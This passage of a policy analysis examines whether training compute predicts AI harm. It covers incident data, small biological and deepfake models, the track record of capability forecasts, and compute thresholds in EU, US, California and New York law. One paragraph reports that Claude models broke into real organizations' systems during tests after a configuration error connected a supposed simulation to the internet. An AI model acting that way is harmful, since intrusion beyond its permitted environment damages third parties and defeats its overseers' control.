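The most direct test of the fourth premise would be to plot actual harm against capability or compute. But public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, and the number of incidents they record for a system depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose one chatbot has a billion conversations and causes harm in one of every million, while another has 10 million conversations and causes harm ten times as often. The first will have 1,000 incidents and the second 100, so the safer chatbot will look ten times worse. Journalists also pay more attention to famous products.

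Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favor a system for reporting adverse events, which would capture harms that never make the news. To calculate rates of harm from these reports, a government would also need to know how much people use each system and for what.

Another problem is that severe harms are so rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the same four.

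The rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts (four in 481 million) isn't useful, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything. Even with a suitable denominator, four incidents would be too few for a precise estimate, since a count of four would be unsurprising if the true average for that amount of testing were anywhere between about one and ten. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are at least as much evidence about a faulty setup as about the models.

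There are no data on catastrophes from which to estimate a relationship with training compute. Three years without a given type of disaster are still just compatible with an average rate of one a year, since at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in three years. Past years also provide little evidence about models that didn't exist yet. Any claim that compute and catastrophe are related therefore has to rest on capability tests and on reasoning about how an attack would work.

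### Serious harm from small models

Some models that can contribute to harm take far less compute to train than a frontier language model. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of 10^26. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. In 2025, researchers used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

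Those viruses are harmless to people, and the typical chatbot user lacks the expertise to use such tools. But specialized data can make up for a lot of compute, which is why a 2023 US order set a lower compute threshold for biological models. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Including them would have made the model more dangerous while using almost the same compute.

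Sexual deepfakes already cause widespread harm. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, took about 150,000 hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips, which is at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' full rated speed. That is nearly 600 times less than 10^26. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, 96 percent of them women. Many were intended for sexual images, and users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. No plausible compute threshold for frontier models would cover this harm, which depends on who has the tools and what they do with them.

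### Compute as a ceiling on the worst case

A supporter of compute thresholds can accept all of this. Thresholds are meant to prevent disasters that could kill thousands or disable a country's infrastructure, whereas deepfakes injure many people one at a time. Such disasters probably require abilities that existing tools don't provide, and those abilities should appear first in the most capable models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, and Anthropic found it harder to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5 than for any earlier model. If s is close to zero in the formula for expected harm, a malicious user or a badly behaved model makes little difference. For example, a model that can't design a new pathogen won't do so however many people ask. Instead of predicting harm, compute would then only have to identify models too weak to cause such disasters, much like the initial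 filter that Heim and Koessler propose.

This argument is much better than the original premise, and the cyber evidence supports it. Its weakness is that the ceiling changes over time. Ho's team estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, though that figure is uncertain. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute an ability needs today would be 36 times too high in two years. Anthropic has already advanced the frontier with some models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, and a user with a large token budget can get more out of a model than its developer's tests suggested. Specialized biological models may need a separate ceiling.

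The ceiling is also uncertain for models larger than any that exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

Compute is therefore more useful for predicting where a dangerous ability will appear first than for predicting who will have it later. In cybersecurity, abilities can spread within months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Defenders can use the months before that happens to fix flaws, as Mozilla has done by using successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox. Each model left fewer bugs for the next to find.

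## How forecasts of AI capability have fared and why experts disagree

Compute may help show where a dangerous ability will appear first, but a government also needs some idea of when. Since before ChatGPT, forecasters have published predictions about what AI would do by specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened, and AI usually advanced faster than predicted.

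### Four ways to make a forecast

The forecasting method closest to the argument about compute is to plot models' benchmark scores against their training compute, fit a curve and use it to predict a larger model's score. This relies on the argument's first two premises, that more compute lowers loss and that lower loss brings abilities at predictable points. If the models come from several developers, it also relies on the third, that compute ranks models across developers and years. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results didn't need the third premise, because OpenAI trained every model in the fit with the same method.

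Other forecasters leave compute out and extend the trend in the best scores on a capability index over time. They don't need to know how compute affects ability, but they assume that chips, spending and better methods will keep raising the index at the same combined rate. Because the index measures general ability, these forecasts can't show when a model will be able to do something specific, such as break into a bank's network.

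Surveys ask people for their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that answers questions every month for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its members are experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Respondents can each make their own assumptions, and the median answer combines all their views. In the eighth round, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which lets researchers see how opinions change.

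In a forecasting tournament, participants predict the answers to questions that will have clear answers by a set date, and are then scored on their predictions. This method requires no assumptions about compute, but it covers only the abilities that the organizers thought to ask about.

None of these methods bears on the fourth premise, that more capability means more harm, unless the question is about damage itself.

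### Two curves with the same beginning

Extrapolating a single benchmark is hard even when progress is perfectly regular. Scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, so they tend to follow an S-curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. In the simplest S-curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double at a fixed interval. A score of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 80 percent means odds of 4. The table compares two invented curves, a fast one whose odds double every two months and a slow one whose odds double every three months.

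| Months after the first test | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% |
| 16 | 58% | 24% |
| 22 | 92% | 56% |

On a test with 100 questions, models on either curve would typically get one question right, then one, then two. Luck could easily change those counts, so nobody could tell the curves apart after four months. A year later they are 34 points apart, but the gap in time is modest, since the slow curve reaches 58 percent about six months after the fast one. Progress could also stall at, say, 30 percent if most of the questions need an ability the models lack, and nobody could rule that out from the early scores.

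In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and blamed some of his own errors on misreading such curves. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

Scores on two recent benchmarks rose faster than the fast curve in the table. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle environment and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The odds of success had doubled about once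 a month since the launch. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the same setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a forecast that assumed the wrong setup could have been 30 points off for that reason alone.

The other benchmark is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. The revision makes the comparison inexact, but on these figures the odds of solving a problem doubled about every six weeks.

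These paths are very hard to predict by extrapolating from scores alone. In March 2026, a forecaster using ARC-AGI-3 had almost nothing to fit a curve to.

### The record since 2021

Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores, including scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that models reached scores that both AI experts and superforecasters had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

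The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that came due first. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

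| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event given a 2.3 percent chance does sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent. If AI in general advances faster than people expect, all four will come out high together. They are therefore closer to one large error than to four, but it is the same error Steinhardt had found.

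The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmarks very poorly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend.

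Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. They expected 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6. They were about right on a test of AI research engineering and fairly close on one of software repair. The FrontierMath forecast was easier to make because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24 percent, which is well into the rise of an S-curve.

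The one clear miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. One test is not enough to show that hacking is especially hard to forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks. Hacking is the ability among the five that safety rules are most obviously concerned with.

### Eighteen months of fast progress

Todd's review covers early 2025 to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster who assumed that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have made fairly good predictions.

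| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most of FRI's panel) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

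Todd made his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where he was more optimistic than most. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. Even they did not foresee how soon AI would approach that level.

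Some forecasts held up. Todd forecast a time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right in October, though his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow 21 months later, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and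 the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd has publicly argued for fast progress, so he is not a neutral scorer, though he is open about his own misses. A bigger weakness is that the record covers only 18 months, all of them a time of rapid progress. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look good over that period, and their record would not show much skill unless it also covered a slow period. Company leaders also see models before the public does, which may explain their accuracy better than good judgment does.

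### A smooth trend that changed slope

General ability has risen more steadily than scores on single tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI took the 17 that set a new record on its capability index and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope, and April 8, 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, nearly twice as fast. The two lines account for 96.5 percent of the variation in the record scores.

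The fit is very good, but it is a fit to data Epoch AI already had. A forecaster in April 2024 could have extrapolated only from the first line. The best model then, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 127. At 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached 141 by November 2025 and 154 around June 2027. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, about 19 months earlier than projected.

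The size and date of the change are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit just as well, and it has since moved the index to a new statistical method, according to its *Our latest work*. But another Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. It compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data left out of the fit.

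Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If that is right, even a careful fit to the earlier scores would not have predicted it, because companies had barely begun to use the training method that caused it. The change also took time to recognize. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new trend.

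### When an ability will arrive and which one it will be

All the misses so far are errors about timing. People had named each ability in advance, but most expected it later than it came. In 2022, the tournament's organizers asked what year AI would win an olympiad gold medal, and the researchers surveyed in 2024 had considered AI solving a Millennium Prize problem.

Forecasters can also fail to foresee which abilities will appear. Scoring rarely reveals this, because a forecasting tournament has no question about an ability that nobody thought of. OpenAI's Pachocki, who has access to unusually good data, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the company's pretraining loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

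Pachocki's forecast states a level of loss but names no ability, the reverse of the olympiad forecast. He extrapolates from recent progress and can say which abilities came with earlier levels of loss, but he made those links after the models existed. For example, he links a loss of about 0.99 to the fluent conversation of GPT-3.5, according to a table in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick.

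Converting a level of loss into a date also requires knowing how quickly loss will fall. Pachocki's window is 0.02 wide. A developer would cross it in about seven weeks at the rate METR measured for OpenAI since February 2026, but in 11 months at the rate METR measured for the years before. In addition, o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, although Pachocki considers lower loss the main source of surprising new abilities.

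The two kinds of error need different remedies. Testers who know what they are looking for can allow for a wrong date by starting early and testing often, but they can't test for an ability nobody has thought of. Some forecasts make both errors at once. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He was wrong about which abilities come together, and this made his predicted date far off.

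### Why experts still disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to predict. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition, so FRI asked forecasters in its tournament whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. AI's progress in a given year can also look very different depending on whether the question is about benchmark scores, revenue or employment. Someone who expected AI to master FrontierMath by 2026 and someone who expected the economy to carry on much as before might have thought they disagreed, but both would have been right.

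Missing data account for more of the disagreement. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute, and the estimate in Epoch AI's data is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Ho's team estimates that a tenfold difference in compute, the width of that range, is worth more than a year of better methods. Two careful people who place GPT-5 at opposite ends of the range will reach very different conclusions about how much recent progress came from compute, and therefore about what happens if spending on compute slows down.

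OpenAI published no official loss curve for its models until November 2026. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing one gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to publish theirs, and Anthropic released a curve in December. The curves are still hard to compare. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. The second model then looks as if it has almost reached Pachocki's window. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, but an outsider would need both companies' figures on the same text to do it.

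Other disputes would remain even with full disclosure, because the two sides have different theories of how progress works. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very fast progress driven by AI systems that automate AI research. Todd cites an assessment that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something it places two years ahead would take 27 to 34 months. This is a strong record for such an aggressive scenario, and its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the early record is weak evidence about the most dramatic part of the scenario, which comes after AI takes over the research, for the same reason that the first four months in the table could not be used to tell the two curves apart.

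The best-known rival view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

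In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep growing fast and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects on society. A model may find a promising drug in days, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a quicker way to test drugs safely. If the same applies to harm, an accurate capability forecast could still be a poor guide to when people will get hurt. The trial in which novices tried laboratory work with and without AI is some evidence for this, since the models knew a great deal of biology and few of the participants finished the work.

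Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results a computer or an expert can easily check. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The recent successes in mathematics are limited evidence against this view, because mathematicians and proof-checking software can verify a proof. But a different gap that Todd had believed in, between known answers and new ideas, closed within about a year. The gap Kapoor's team describes may last longer. They plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which should show whether it is closing.

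Track records could help people decide which forecasters to believe, at least about the near future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record on AGI itself. So far, however, track records have been little help in judging forecasts of the largest risks. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term dangers, including human extinction. Those questions ranged from carbon capture to nuclear weapons, so accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative. The next large group of the tournament's questions is due to be settled in 2030.

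## Compute thresholds in law

The European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have each based a rule partly on the idea that governments can use training compute to identify in advance which models need safety requirements.

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can add models below the line | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
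| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public reports, plus a safety framework for large developers | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

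### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold.

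The procedure is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

1. Before the main pretraining run, the developer estimates how much compute the model will use in total.
2. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the developer keeps track, because later training may take the model over the line.
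3. With its notification, the developer can argue that the model won't be among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, which can include forecasts of benchmark results.
4. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it.

Average performance is easier to forecast than specific abilities, so such a forecast is better evidence about whether a model will match the best models than about whether it can break into a network. Developers can't avoid the duties by citing their safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk.

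The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria it can weigh, including the size of the model and its dataset, benchmark results, and reach, such as 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

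The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

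### The American rules

President Biden's 2023 order mainly required companies to give the government information. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold for biological models was low enough to cover the DNA model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3, which used too little compute to reach the general threshold.

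The EU has no equivalent threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that generates DNA sequences doesn't meet that description, however much compute its training used.

California's law covers "frontier developers," meaning those that have "trained, or initiated the training of," a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A company can therefore come under the law before it finishes training its model. When it releases a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write a framework for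 managing catastrophic risks and publish the results of their risk assessments. These reports go to the public, while the EU's similar disclosures go to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

California's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

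### What a developer has to count

California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model. The EU's general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a teacher model used in distillation.

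A developer that trains on AI-written text that isn't public has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any text it discarded. For example, a developer might use a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, then train on the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80 percent of the EU's threshold, before training begins.

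Under the EU guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A model pretrained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its developer later used another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Separate rules apply when a different company modifies the model.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward a threshold. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to remeasure its compute each time. The second reason is much weaker now that companies have scaled up reinforcement learning.

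A developer can also estimate its compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their rated speed, a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234. The EU accepts an error of 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25. This error hardly matters for most models, because their compute is far from the threshold.

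It matters more that regulators have to take companies' compute figures on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Bommasani and colleagues cite experience with AI policy in New York to warn that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and test results.

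### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter because compute is measurable, known before training and easy to check. They think regulators should use thresholds to identify models that may pose large risks and to make companies invest in understanding those risks. In their view, a law could also require precautions for models above the threshold, provided it lets developers drop them if they prove unnecessary. But they think most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute at all.

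The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that Hooker considers the relationship between training compute and risk unstable, that she thinks more compute does not always mean more risk, and that she objects that thresholds ignore what a model can gain from extra compute during use. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and describes the existing rules inaccurately.

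Later evidence supports much of Hooker's description. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, and AISI's agents became much better at hacking when they could use more tokens. Heim and Koessler's reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, since a filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It is less convincing on the complaint that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, because a fixed filter will eventually miss models with a dangerous ability if the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

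Ansari describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that could give a model frontier abilities while its training compute stays below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or rely on heavy computation during use. The EU guidelines address much of this by requiring a developer that builds on existing parameters to count the compute that went into them. No rule counts computation during use, and the EU also doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model.

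The expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California's governor in June 2025 agrees with Heim and Koessler on how to use compute thresholds and with Hooker on many of the thresholds' faults. It advises against using training compute alone, partly because language, image and other models need very different amounts of compute, and because compute doesn't measure how developers distribute a model or how people use it. The report suggests that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort.

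The report also cautions against generic tests based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models. Three months later, California adopted a law that uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers and a revenue threshold to decide which of them have heavier duties. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours if the chips run at half their rated speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $112 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay even if it had hardly any revenue. Under the California law, that start-up would have to publish a transparency report but would not need a risk framework.

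### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

A compute threshold can cover a harmless model, which wastes the developer's and the regulator's time and money. It can also exclude a dangerous model, in which case the law doesn't require anyone to look for the danger.

A lower compute threshold covers more harmless models but misses fewer dangerous ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the lower threshold would cover 84 more. Suppose that a review costs €2 million per model, and that one of those 84 could contribute to a disaster costing €50 billion. Reviewing all 84 would cost €168 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than about a third of a percentage point. If the law instead required safeguards costing €100 million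 per model, the total would be €8.4 billion, and the chance would have to fall by about 17 points. These costs are invented, but they show why the EU and California can both defend a rough threshold for reporting and testing but could not easily defend one for expensive safeguards.

A fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models over time, because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. For a dangerous ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how that requirement would fall if efficiency rose sixfold a year, as Ho's team estimated, or fourfold or twentyfold, as the team found for single model families.

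| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed two years later | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 20 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| Twentyfold | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months |

In each case, the training compute needed for an ability that starts at California's threshold falls below the EU's within two years. More developers can then train a model with that ability. With 1,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years, but one of 2.8 × 10^24 would take 65 days. The compute needed may fall more slowly for small developers if, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, many improvements help only in very large training runs.

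A regulator could lower the threshold by the same factor each year, but the number of models above even a fixed threshold is growing fast. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and two were above 10^26. They expect 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90 percent intervals).

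These numbers come from a projection of the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. The projection assigns 30 to 40 percent of that compute to training models for release, then divides this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The count includes some models that EU law wouldn't cover because they won't be available in Europe. It also leaves out modified versions made by other companies, some of which the law could cover.

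In May 2025, Epoch AI similarly forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on public estimates of training compute. Kaplan has said that such estimates have typically been too high for Anthropic's models, so both forecasts may be too high near the 10^26 line, though his statement concerns only one company.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. In their median forecast, this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, a manageable number for a regulator. But the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given ability fell. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold set at the compute an ability needs today will be 576 times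 too high in two years.

The EU's rebuttal procedure has a similar weakness. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and expects this standard to rise as capabilities improve. By 2028, a developer might show that its model is far behind the frontier even if the model can hack as well as the best ones of 2026. That gap wouldn't show that the model is safe, although society may have better defenses against it by then.

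Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering it as methods improve, and a case for raising it if the models above it prove safe or if it starts to burden small developers. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. That would leave regulators with fewer models to oversee, but judging by Anthropic's disclosure, it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from any Claude model between the current and proposed thresholds, including some that advanced the state of the art in 2026.

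### Which recent models the laws cover

| Model | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | California's line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | About 6 × 10^25, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Above | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | Over 10^26, by an outside estimate | Above | Above |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Not disclosed | Below |

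The EU's lower threshold covers more frontier models. GPT-5 exceeds it even at the low end of estimates of its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B also exceeds it, but Meta released that model before August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic hasn't said how far below 10^26 its models are. If any of them used less than 10^25, the EU could still cover it by designating it, but California's law has no way to cover a capable model below its threshold.

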